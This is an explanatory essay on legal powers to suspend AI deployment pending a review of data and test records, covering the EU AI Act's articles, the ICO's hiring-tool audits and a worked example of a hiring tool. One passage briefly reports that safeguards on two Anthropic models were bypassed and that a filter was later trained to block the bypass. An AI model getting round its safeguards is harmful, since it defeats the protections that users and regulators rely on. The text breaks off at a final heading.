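# Regulatory powers to suspend AI deployment or evaluation pending a data review

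## What is a suspension pending a data review?

A suspension pending a data review is a public authority's temporary order to halt an AI system, or safety tests of one, until someone has examined the data behind it. The authority can issue the order without finding that the developer broke the law. It acts because the developer cannot show where its data came from or produce reliable records of its tests, and it lifts the order when the developer meets stated conditions. AI laws rarely include this power, and regulators who want it mostly use powers from product safety or data protection law.

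Suppose a company sells a hiring tool. Employers upload a job description and CVs, and the tool ranks the applicants. The company trained it on 900,000 career profiles. It got 600,000 of them from its own customers, under contract, and bought the other 300,000 from a data broker that has since closed. The purchased file has no record of its source, dates or terms of use. An inspector asks where the broker got the profiles, and nobody at the company knows.

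The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, found a similar case when it audited companies that build AI hiring tools between August 2023 and May 2024. Its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), describes an "Organisation A" that bought candidate profiles in bulk without checking where the sellers had got them. Organisation A had also tried to split its database into training and testing sets, but the auditors could not tell how it kept them apart. Other vendors work at a much larger scale. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which sells software for assessing applicants. According to the National Law Review's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*, they allege that it builds profiles from sources such as LinkedIn pages, location data and cookies without applicants' knowledge. Their complaint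 refers to the profiles of more than a billion people, which is too many for anyone to trace back to their sources by hand years later.

### What each kind of record proves

Documentation is the written account a developer must keep of a system's data, design and tests. Records are the datasets, test transcripts, scores and logs on which that account is based. A company can have polished documentation but no records to support it, so a data review has to cover the records themselves.

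Training data shows what a system learned from. Its provenance is the traceable history of where the data came from, who collected it, on what terms, and what anyone has done to it since. Together, the data and its provenance show whether the company had a right to use it, but they are weak evidence of how the system behaves. A hiring tool trained on properly sourced CVs can still rank women below men if the employers whose past decisions it learned from did the same.

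Safety evaluation records show that the company ran a test, which version of the system it tested, and that the published score follows from what happened in the test. Small details can change whether a system passes. Many of the vendors in the ICO's audits checked for bias with the "four-fifths rule", under which every group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a hiring tool shortlists 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 0.76 and the tool fails. But suppose the company guessed applicants' gender from their names, as several of the audited vendors did, and guessed wrong for one man in ten and one woman in ten. With equal numbers of each, the group it labels "men" has a shortlisting rate of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 38 = 48.8%, and the group it labels "women" has a rate of 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 50 = 39.2%. The ratio is now 0.803, and the same tool passes. Nobody could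 detect this from the score without the record of how the company assigned the labels.

This is why the lists of questions a vendor must be able to answer are so long. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the EU AI Act's requirements for hiring tools into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The questions cover who annotated the test data, where it came from, and, if it contains personal information, for what purpose it was first collected.

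Operating logs show what a system did once employers began to use it. The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically over their lifetime so that investigators can reconstruct how they functioned, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for as little as six months, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). Reviewers who start work a year after an applicant was rejected may therefore have all the documentation but none of the logs.

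### Unlawful, poor and unverifiable data

People run together three complaints about data that call for different responses.

Data is unlawful when someone has shown that the company had no right to obtain it or no right to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets recent copyright cases as treating these questions separately, with courts tending to accept training as a permitted use of a work but being much stricter about how the developer acquired its copy.

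Data is poor when someone has measured it and found problems such as job titles ten years out of date, hardly any applicants over fifty, or outcomes with the wrong labels. Poor data can be lawful, and someone may take data unlawfully because it is excellent.

No one can tell whether the broker's 300,000 profiles are lawful or stolen, or whether they fairly represent the workforce or come from only one industry in one city. Data with such poorly documented origins seems to be common. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and only 7.1% of them declare their training datasets in the metadata. Of the 105 entries in the tables of *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), 43 carry only a code for undisclosed, in-house or web-collected data. The tutorial adds that the code is not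 a finding about legality. Both figures probably overstate the problem for a regulator, since a developer that publishes nothing may still have complete records, though outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

Unverifiable data is the hard case because the regulator has no finding to act on, so the law must settle who bears the risk of the missing evidence. If the regulator must first prove a breach, a company that kept no records is better off than one whose careful records reveal a fault, and every vendor has a reason to keep less. If the company must prove that its data is sound, it has a reason to keep more. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws on aviation to argue that whoever deploys a system should bear the burden of proving its continued validity. The AI Act partly follows this approach. According to the European Commission's *Article 83* page, a national authority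 that finds that a high-risk system's technical documentation "is not available" sets the provider a deadline. If the problem persists, the authority must restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw the system, without having to show that it hurt anyone.

A serious objection to this is that a regulator can verify that tests took place and documents exist without judging whether either was any good, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out. Whether such checks improve safety depends on how well the rule-makers guessed which processes prevent harm. The hiring tool might rank people fairly despite the unclear third of its data, while a competitor with flawless records discriminates. The gap is also not always the vendor's fault. Many vendors build on another company's general-purpose model, and Punzi and colleagues show that the AI Act entitles them only to high-level information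 about that model and its data. Only the authorities receive the fuller documentation.

As the objection says, missing evidence proves very little about harm. That does not mean the regulator should wait, because either the company has the evidence that would settle the question or no one does. But it seems that an order based on so little evidence should be provisional and easy to reverse.

### Suspensions, fines, recalls, bans and deletion orders

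An authority must find a breach before it can impose a fine, and a fine leaves the tool running. The hiring company could pay the fine and go on ranking applicants with the same 900,000 profiles behind the tool.

A recall also switches a system off. The AI Act defines it as any measure that aims at returning a system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it (quoted in Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). A recall and a suspension look the same to an employer who can no longer use the system, but a suspension includes a way for it to end, whereas nothing in the definition of a recall provides for the system's return to use. A permanent ban goes further because it rests on a judgement that no evidence would make the use acceptable, and nobody has reached that judgement about the hiring tool.

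A model deletion order requires a company to destroy a model because of the data that went into it. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, traces it to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, and describes the usual wording as a "no bad bytes" rule, under which the company must delete anything that derives "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data. If 300 of the hiring company's 900,000 profiles (0.03%) turned out to be stolen, the company would still have to delete the whole model. Wilf-Townsend objects that this ignores how much the bad data contributed, whether the company knew, and what the model is worth. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, by Christina Lee, adds that enforcers now seek deletion both when the harm lay in how the developer made the model and when it lies in how people use it. The hiring company fits neither case, because so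 far nobody has shown any harm. A deletion order would be wrong for it anyway, because if the broker's contract turned up a month later, a regulator could lift a suspension the same day, but the company could only get a deleted model back by training it again.

### What the order stops

An authority with doubts about the hiring tool could suspend use of the system, the data, or the test results, with very different effects on employers and applicants.

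When the system is stopped, employers in the middle of a hiring round go back to reading CVs themselves while applicants wait.

An order to stop using the data bars the company from training on the 300,000 profiles, selling them or consulting them. A model already trained on the profiles does not change, so the order affects only the next version. Organisation A's product, however, searched a stored database of candidates, so freezing the doubtful profiles would immediately remove those people from the results.

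The authority can also leave both alone and refuse to rely on the company's bias test, for example because the company tested the tool on profiles used to train it. Where the law requires a valid test before sale, this refusal in effect halts new sales until the company runs a better test. Where the law requires no test, the refusal has no practical effect. Refusing to rely on a test is different from ordering the company to stop testing. An authority might have reason to order that if the test itself used personal data unlawfully, but the tool would then stay on sale with one check fewer.

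### The four parts of a working power

Perez divides any power to stop a machine into four questions: what people can technically stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. When the problem is missing evidence, the questions about evidence have to be addressed before anyone suspects anything, and returning the machine to service has to be treated as a separate question. A power to suspend pending a data review therefore needs a duty to keep records, a right to see them, authority to halt, and a release condition. In the hiring case, removing any one of these would cause a different failure.

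Without a duty to keep records, the company could truthfully tell an inspector that it has no record of where the 300,000 profiles came from, and it would have broken no rule. The duty must be drafted carefully because it can conflict with data protection law. In the same audits, the ICO told vendors to delete training and test datasets once they no longer needed them. A company can obey both rules if the duty is stricter about the history of the data than about its content. It can then erase the people's CVs but keep the contract, date, source and a description of each batch.

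Without a right to see the records, the regulator depends on companies' cooperation. The ICO's hiring audits were consensual. They produced 296 recommendations, of which the vendors accepted 97% in full and the rest in part, and the auditors stopped no tool. The ICO's later report, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on conversations with more than 30 employers who volunteered, and describes the exercise as "not an audit or investigation". Such cooperation can improve practice across an industry, but it is unlikely to find the hiring company, which has strong reasons not to volunteer. The right to see records must also extend up the supply chain, since the firm that trained the underlying model may hold the missing answers.

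A regulator without the authority to halt a system can only ask the company to stop, however much it knows. Perez had two language models independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In 972 of them, nothing stopped the system. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but no one had the means in place. The missing piece was legal authority in 506 of the 632 and technology in the other 126. Perez acknowledges that this split depends heavily on a coding rule that counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The finding is still easy to believe for a hiring tool, because the company could switch it off in minutes and the only open question is who can make it do so. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, including those of the EU, China, Korea and Vietnam.

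A suspension without a release condition tends to end badly. It can become a ban, and this risk is acute when the data cannot be verified, because the evidence the regulator is waiting for may never have existed. The broker has closed, so if the suspension can be lifted only by producing the broker's paperwork, the tool is permanently banned without any finding against it. The order can also lapse because employers complain, before anyone has learned more about the profiles. None of the forty instruments fully specifies when a system may resume. In the best-known recent case, the parties had to improvise. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending on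 July 1, after the company had trained a filter that blocked the bypass.

Perez proposes that every stop order should state its reasons, expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary, and name the conditions for resuming and the person who may certify that the company has met them. Such conditions could let the hiring company either trace the 300,000 profiles to a lawful source, or drop them, retrain on the 600,000 it can account for, and pass a bias test in which applicants state their own gender.

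## Can EU authorities halt a high-risk system that lacks documentation?

From 2 December 2027, EU authorities can halt a high-risk system that lacks documentation, after giving the provider time to fix the problem. The AI Act gives them no power to suspend a high-risk system on sale, but they can achieve something similar by ordering a correction and then restricting, prohibiting, withdrawing or recalling the system. This is easiest when a provider has no technical documentation at all. If the documentation exists but is too thin to check, the authority needs either a reason to suspect risk or an older product law, and it is still uncertain how that law fits with the AI Act. Until December 2027, authorities have enforcement powers, but providers have no duty to keep the documentation.

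### What a provider must record

Article 10 requires providers to develop high-risk systems on training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria. Their data governance must cover the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The hiring company cannot say where the broker got the 300,000 profiles, which is probably a breach whatever the quality of the profiles. The regulator therefore has a finding to act on even though nobody can tell whether the data is lawful.

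Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before it sells the system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents, which include the system's purpose, provider and version; where the training data came from and how the provider selected and labelled it; and signed and dated test reports. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues also has providers confirm that they update the documentation whenever they change the system's architecture or add another company's components.

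*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets smaller companies write less documentation by using a simplified form that the Commission has to draw up. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) puts the upper limit at 750 employees and €150 million in turnover, so many vendors of hiring tools could probably use the form. Its contents will determine how much information about data provenance an inspector can expect from these companies.

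Article 12 requires automatic logs, which must cover events that help to show when a system may present a risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists the documents that providers must keep for ten years: the technical documentation, the quality management documentation, the declaration that the system meets EU rules, and any decisions by outside certifiers. The list does not include datasets, so a company can delete its training data and still comply with Article 18 as long as it keeps its description of the data.

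If a provider goes bankrupt, its member state decides how to preserve the documentation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI*. That rule would not have preserved the broker's papers, because the broker sold data and was never the provider of an AI system.

### What an authority can inspect

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the EU market, find problem systems through information that companies must file, outside alerts and their own investigations. Once an authority has picked a high-risk system, the provider must give the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. The European Commission's *Article 74* page adds that the access can be remote.

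Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons and need the code to assess whether the system conforms, and it must first have exhausted tests based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. An authority investigating the hiring company could meet these conditions fairly easily because the data records are missing, but the code would not show where the broker got its profiles.

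Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, recall that while the Act was still a draft, critics warned that the power to access datasets could prove unworkable because the datasets might no longer exist. The legislators kept the power and added no duty to retain the data.

An authority that finds no records can still test the system. Article 74 extends *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the EU's general law on product checks, to AI systems. Under that law, inspectors can arrive unannounced, enter business premises and obtain products under a false identity. An inspector could subscribe to the hiring tool in an invented employer's name and send it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender. This would produce evidence of how the tool behaves, but not of where its data came from.

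If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model and the authority cannot get the information it needs about that model, the authority can ask the Commission's AI Office, which has 30 days to supply any information it considers relevant, according to the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*.

### Missing documentation: Article 83

Under Article 83, an authority can act without proving that a system poses a risk. The article covers technical documentation that "is not available" and other formal faults, such as a missing declaration of conformity or a failure to register in the EU database. The authority must first give the provider a deadline to correct the fault, but the Act sets no minimum or maximum length for it. Any measure that follows must be "appropriate and proportionate".

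The AI Act distinguishes a withdrawal, which stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, from a recall, which also covers systems already in customers' hands (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). If the authority only withdraws the hiring tool, employers who already have it can keep using it to rank applicants. The authority would need a recall to stop them, and a recall is much harder to defend as proportionate when the only proven fault is incomplete documentation.

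It is also unclear whether "not available" covers incomplete documentation. Suppose the hiring company hands over a 200-page file in which one line describes the purchased profiles. The company can say that its documentation is available, and the wording of Article 83 supports it. The article lists a missing declaration of conformity and one "not drawn up correctly" as separate faults, but for technical documentation it lists only unavailability. The equivalent list in the EU's 2008 model text for product laws does cover incomplete documentation, so the narrower wording looks deliberate.

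The authority can reply that Annex IV sets minimum contents, so a file without them is not the documentation that Article 11 requires. This reading fits the article's purpose better, because otherwise a provider could satisfy it with a file full of padding. But an authority that relied on this reading alone could lose in court.

### A system that presents a risk: Article 79

Article 79 applies when an authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, meaning a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended use. The authority must then evaluate whether the system complies with the whole Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page. If a hiring tool may discriminate, the authority must also involve the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

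If the authority finds a breach, it must order the company to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it within 15 working days at most. The article does not require the breach to have caused the suspected risk. So an authority that opened its evaluation because it suspected sex discrimination can base the order on the missing provenance of the 300,000 profiles, which is much easier to prove than discrimination.

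If the company does not take adequate action in time, the authority must take provisional measures in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states, including how long the measures will last and what the company argued. If neither the Commission nor any national authority objects within three months, the measures count as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the system in their countries too.

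If there is an objection, the dispute goes to the Commission under Article 81. The Commission consults the national authority and the company, and must decide within six months of the original notification. If it finds the measure justified, every member state has to restrict the system; otherwise, the first state has to withdraw the measure. The national measure stays in force while the Commission decides.

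Missing records alone probably do not amount to a "risk" under EU product law, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A missing contract is weak evidence of either. The authority would do better to look first for evidence of how the system behaves, such as lopsided shortlists or complaints, though it needs only enough to open an evaluation.

Neither article allows an immediate halt, because the provider always gets time to correct the fault first. To act faster, an authority would have to show a "serious risk" under Article 19 of Regulation 2019/1020, which requires a proper risk assessment. The missing data could make that assessment harder.

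### Poor documentation without any sign of risk

That leaves a gap when the hiring company's documentation is useless for tracing where the data came from, but nobody has seen the tool treat anyone unfairly. Article 83 may not apply because the documentation is available, and Article 79 may not apply because nobody has a reason to suspect risk.

Article 16 of Regulation 2019/1020 seems to let authorities halt such a system. They must act if a product endangers its users' health or safety, or if it "does not conform" to EU product law, even without a risk. Technical documentation too thin for anyone to assess breaches Article 11 of the AI Act, so the system does not conform. The authority must then set a deadline for correcting the breach. If the breach persists, the authority must ensure that the product is taken off the market or its supply is stopped or restricted.

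The provider has a good argument against this. Regulation 2019/1020 does not apply where a more specific EU law regulates the same matter with the same objective. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou describe the AI Act as the more specific law, with the older regulation applying only where the Act has no specific rules. A provider could argue that the legislators wrote specific rules for risky systems and for formal faults but chose not to write one for poor documentation.

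Article 16 probably still applies. A recital to the AI Act says that Regulation 2019/1020 should apply "in its entirety" and that authorities should have all the enforcement powers in both laws. A recital to Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the Act, treats Article 16 measures as part of the general powers of market surveillance authorities, so the AI Office may use them on the systems it supervises. It would be odd if the AI Office could use a power against one hiring tool that a national authority could not use against a competing tool. The question is still open, however, and Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou found that no national court had yet referred a question about Regulation 2019/1020 to the EU's Court of Justice.

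Even if Article 16 applies, it is poorly suited to suspending a system. Its corrective actions include "setting prior conditions" for selling a product, which is close to a release condition, but authorities may use that option only when the product is liable to present a risk in certain conditions or to certain users. For the hiring tool, an authority would instead have to order the company to complete the documentation and then restrict sales until it does.

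Article 26 of the same regulation requires border officials to hold a product if its documents are missing or if there is "reasonable doubt" about their authenticity, accuracy or completeness, even if they find no danger. Under Article 27, they must release it after four working days if the other import formalities are complete, unless a market surveillance authority asks them to keep holding it. This is very close to a suspension pending a data review. It would apply to a shipment of toys with a doubtful test certificate, but not to a hiring tool that employers use through a web browser, because the tool never passes through customs.

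### When companies must stop by themselves

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, even without an order from an authority. The hiring company would have this duty as soon as it realised that it could not document the broker's profiles.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system, such as an employer) must itself suspend use if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk in the sense of Article 79. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. An employer that noticed the tool shortlisted 50% of men and 38% of women would have to do both without waiting for an inspector.

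This is the quickest halt in the Act, because the employer does not have to wait for a hearing or a deadline before stopping. But it depends on the employer noticing a problem. Employers do not receive the technical documentation, so they are unlikely to learn that a third of the training data has no known source. They also have a reason not to compare shortlisting rates too closely, since the comparison could require them to stop using a tool they have paid for. The Act does not specify when an employer may start using the tool again.

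### What authorities can do before December 2027

The duties for hiring tools and other listed uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The legislators said they did this because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. They did not change the general start date, so the enforcement chapter has applied since 2 August 2026.

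The rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, and both Article 83 and the right to see datasets cover only high-risk systems. So an authority that finds a hiring tool with no documentation today cannot order the documentation or halt the tool for lacking it. The employer's duty to suspend use has not started either.

Article 79 covers all AI systems, so in principle an authority can already evaluate a tool that seems dangerous. But it can order a correction only if the tool breaks a rule that currently applies. The rules that currently apply are mainly the bans in Article 5, such as the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace. If a hiring tool discriminates without using a banned practice, authorities would have to rely on other laws, including data protection law.

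Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital in the 2026 amendments, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then can go on selling others of the same type and model without new obligations. A company with poor records therefore has a strong reason to sell its first licence before December 2027. Systems meant for public authorities, such as a state employment agency's tool, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

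The exemption may cover more than the documentation duties. Article 111(2) determines whether "this Regulation" applies at all, with the Article 5 bans as the stated exception. Read literally, it would also exempt an old hiring tool from Article 79. But the recital describes only an exemption from additional obligations, requirements and certification, so under that reading authorities could still use Article 79. They will probably have to argue this point in their first cases.

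Many countries may also have nobody ready to bring those cases. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. A year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had formally notified the Commission of their single points of contact for the Act, and the notifications from Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were still provisional. The other 19 member states had not notified a contact point, though some may have named an authority.

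Each member state can largely choose which body supervises hiring tools. If the developer of a general-purpose model sells its own hiring tool built on that model, the AI Office supervises the tool instead.

### A hiring tool in January 2028

Suppose the hiring company first sells its tool on 6 December 2027, four days after the duties start. On Monday 10 January 2028, an inspector examines the tool's technical documentation. It describes the model and reports a bias test, but contains no dataset records for the 300,000 purchased profiles.

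The authority could treat this as missing documentation, relying on Article 83 and, in case a court reads that article narrowly, on Article 16 of Regulation 2019/1020. Or it could test the tool for risk. Suppose the inspector subscribes under an assumed name and submits 1,000 pairs of matching CVs, and the tool shortlists 500 of the men and 380 of the women. The authority then has good reason to open an evaluation under Article 79.

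The dates below assume no public holidays and one hearing, with the minimum ten working days' notice, for both the order and the measure that follows it. The authority chooses the 30-day deadline in the middle column, and the evaluation in the right-hand column takes a month.

| Step | Missing documentation (Articles 83 and 16) | Suspected risk (Article 79) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority gives the company its findings | 10 January 2028 | 11 February 2028 |
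| Authority orders a correction | 25 January | 28 February |
| Deadline for the company | 24 February | 20 March (the legal maximum) |
| Authority halts the tool in its own country | 25 February | 21 March |
| Other states must follow if nobody objects | No fixed date | After 21 June |
| Latest date for a Commission decision if someone objects | None | 21 September |

The tool stays in use for more than six weeks in the first case and ten weeks in the second. If the authority found only a documentation fault, it would probably ban new sales but let existing customers keep using the tool. The CV test results could justify a recall that switches the tool off for every employer in the country.

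A halt based on the documentation can also spread to other member states. Under Regulation 2019/1020, once one authority decides that a product is non-compliant, authorities in other member states presume the same unless their own investigation shows otherwise. But there is no three-month deadline, so the spread could take much longer.

Suppose that on 15 May the company presents a version trained only on the 600,000 profiles it can account for, with full provenance records and a new bias test. The new version may need a fresh conformity assessment, but the company can do that itself, because biometric systems are the only listed use that currently involves outside certifiers. The authority has no deadline for checking the new version. If the check takes four weeks, the authority lifts the measure on 12 June.

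In the risk case, that is nine days before the other states would have had to act, so the company has to convince only one authority. If it had finished its work in July, it might have had to convince authorities in up to 27 countries, and the Act has no procedure for reversing their measures together.

The Act does not expressly require an authority to lift a measure once the fault is gone. That duty has to come from the general requirement of proportionality and from Articles 83 and 16, which justify a measure only while the breach "persists". If the company keeps the broker's profiles, the breach will persist for as long as it sells the tool.

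## What can the European Commission do about a general-purpose model?

The European Commission can demand a model developer's documents, test the model itself, and request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, because the amendment that postponed the duties for hiring tools did not change those for general-purpose models. Its procedural rules also let it urgently keep a model off the market before a final finding. Missing training records alone would probably not justify such an order, and a court might strike down the power because the AI Act does not mention it. So far the Commission has used only its power to request information.

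### What developers must document

Suppose the hiring tool runs on a language model that another company released in March 2026. That company trained the model partly on a text archive bought from a reseller, who kept no record of where the texts came from.

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the model company must write technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. It must keep this documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include, at a minimum, the type and provenance of the training data and how the company obtained and selected it. The model company cannot state the provenance of the archive, so it is probably in breach.

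The company must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary should help people exercise their rights, especially in copyright and data protection. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it has to list the websites that supplied the most data. But the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* asks for a summary that is comprehensive but not technically detailed. The company could probably publish an acceptable summary that mentions a purchased archive without showing that the seller had the right to sell it. Outsiders cannot see such a gap in provenance, although they can see at once when a summary is missing.

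Developers who release a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence do not have to write the technical documentation. They must still provide the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could spread across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

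Article 55 adds duties for developers of systemic-risk models. According to a European Commission question-and-answer document, they must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and attack. They must also document their adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model do harm. Missing test records can therefore breach the Act, as can missing training records.

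### From a request for documents to a withdrawal

The Commission usually starts with a request under Article 91. It can ask for the documentation and for "any additional information" it needs to judge whether the model company complies, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company could truthfully reply that it has no records for the archive, but it would then be admitting the breach.

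Under Article 89(2), a company that builds on someone else's model, such as a hiring vendor, can help start this process by complaining to the Commission that the model's developer has broken the Act. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an anonymous channel that the AI Office runs for staff and contractors of model developers. An engineer who remembers buying the archive may be the only person who can alert the Commission to it.

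If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists this ground separately from the investigation of systemic risks, so the Commission does not need to suspect harm before it tests a badly documented model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access the company must then give evaluators. Article 2 covers the model's programming interface, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and lets evaluators inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. Their access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. PPC Land (2026) reported that the business association AI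 & Partners objected during consultation on the draft that employee-level access would mean something different at every company. The final text kept the clause.

The list does not mention training datasets, but it is not exhaustive, and the Commission can ask for information about them under Article 91. Evaluators with the weights could check whether the model reproduces passages from particular books, which would be some evidence that the archive contained them. The weights would not show who sold the books or on what terms. An evaluation is much better at replacing missing safety tests, because the evaluators can run new ones.

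Article 93 lets the Commission act on what it finds. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can request measures "where necessary and appropriate", of these kinds:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of an EU representative for developers based elsewhere;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
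- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Act sets no risk threshold for requesting a model's withdrawal. On the wording alone, the Commission could request withdrawal of the hiring vendor's underlying model because of the undocumented archive, without an evaluation. In practice, it would have to show that a milder request would not work. Withdrawal could also disable every product that depends on the model, including the hiring tool, so it is harder to defend than recalling a single tool.

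The compliance power covers Articles 53 and 54 but, oddly, not Article 55. If a developer has lost the records of its safety tests, the Commission can use this power to demand the evaluation results that belong in the Article 53 documentation. But to make the developer carry out its other Article 55 duties, the Commission has to find a systemic risk, go straight to restricting the model, or rely on the threat of a fine.

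The Commission's requests are effective because it can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, fails to answer a request for information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. For any company with sales below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is three years' revenue for a start-up with sales of €5 million.

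A rich developer could pay the fine and keep its model on sale, because nothing in these articles lets the Commission itself switch the model off. The Commission has stronger powers over some AI systems. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the July 2026 amendment introduced inspections and recurring penalty payments for systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI inside very large platforms and search engines. If a company sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office could inspect its premises over the tool but would have only the weaker powers over the model.

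Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days, up from 14 in the draft, for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and investigative steps restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If the conduct is continuing, the five years start only when it stops, so a developer that never documents its training data may gain nothing by waiting.

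If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a decision. Under Article 6(2) of the implementing regulation, it can reopen the case if that decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, if the requested measures did not work, if the company broke binding commitments, or if the systemic risk changed significantly. The Commission could therefore reopen the case if the model company produced a contract for the archive that later turned out to be forged. This helps protect against false records, but it reopens only the proceedings for a fine and does not by itself take the model off the market.

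The rules do not state when a withdrawn model may return. The closest provision to a release condition is Article 93(3), which lets the Commission make a developer's commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This provision covers only systemic-risk models and commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The model company could offer to retrain without the archive, but the Act has no formal procedure for settling the case that way.

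### Can missing records justify an urgent halt?

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures against a developer, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission can do this before it opens proceedings for a fine. It needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning the evidence points to one at first sight, and the matter must be urgent because of "a risk of serious damage to health, safety requirements, or other grounds" of public interest.

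The model company's empty entry for the archive would easily support the prima facie finding. Urgency is much harder to show. The archive has lacked records since the day the model went on sale, and the Commission would have to explain why the problem cannot wait another two months. Article 92 also provides a slower remedy by letting the AI Office evaluate a model when the documents are insufficient. The open-source exemption also weighs against urgency, because legislators would hardly have allowed developers to release ordinary models with no technical documentation if they thought that a lack of documentation was itself a risk of serious damage.

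The Commission could answer that it does not need to show serious damage in every case. The sentence in Article 5(3) is clumsy, and "other grounds relating to the public interest" could be a separate reason for urgency. Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the general law on product checks, gives this reading some support. In very similar words, it lets authorities skip a hearing in urgent cases on health, safety or public interest grounds, without mentioning serious damage. The AI Act protects public interests including fundamental rights, and the EU's charter of those rights covers personal data and intellectual property. If the archive seemed to contain hospital letters, for example, each further day the model stayed on the market could expose patients whose details it repeats.

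But the Commission would then be acting on signs of what the archive contained, as well as on the missing records. Without such signs, it could only argue that the archive might contain something harmful. EU courts let authorities take precautions before they have full proof, but not against a purely hypothetical risk, so missing training records alone would probably not justify precautions.

Missing safety records could justify suspending a model. Suppose the developer of a systemic-risk model says its tests showed the model could not break into hospital networks, but it has lost the transcripts. Outside researchers then use the model to break into a test network. The damage from a real attack could be severe, and the developer has no records to counter the researchers' result. The Commission could reasonably keep the model off the market while it ran its own tests.

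### Does the AI Act allow interim measures against models?

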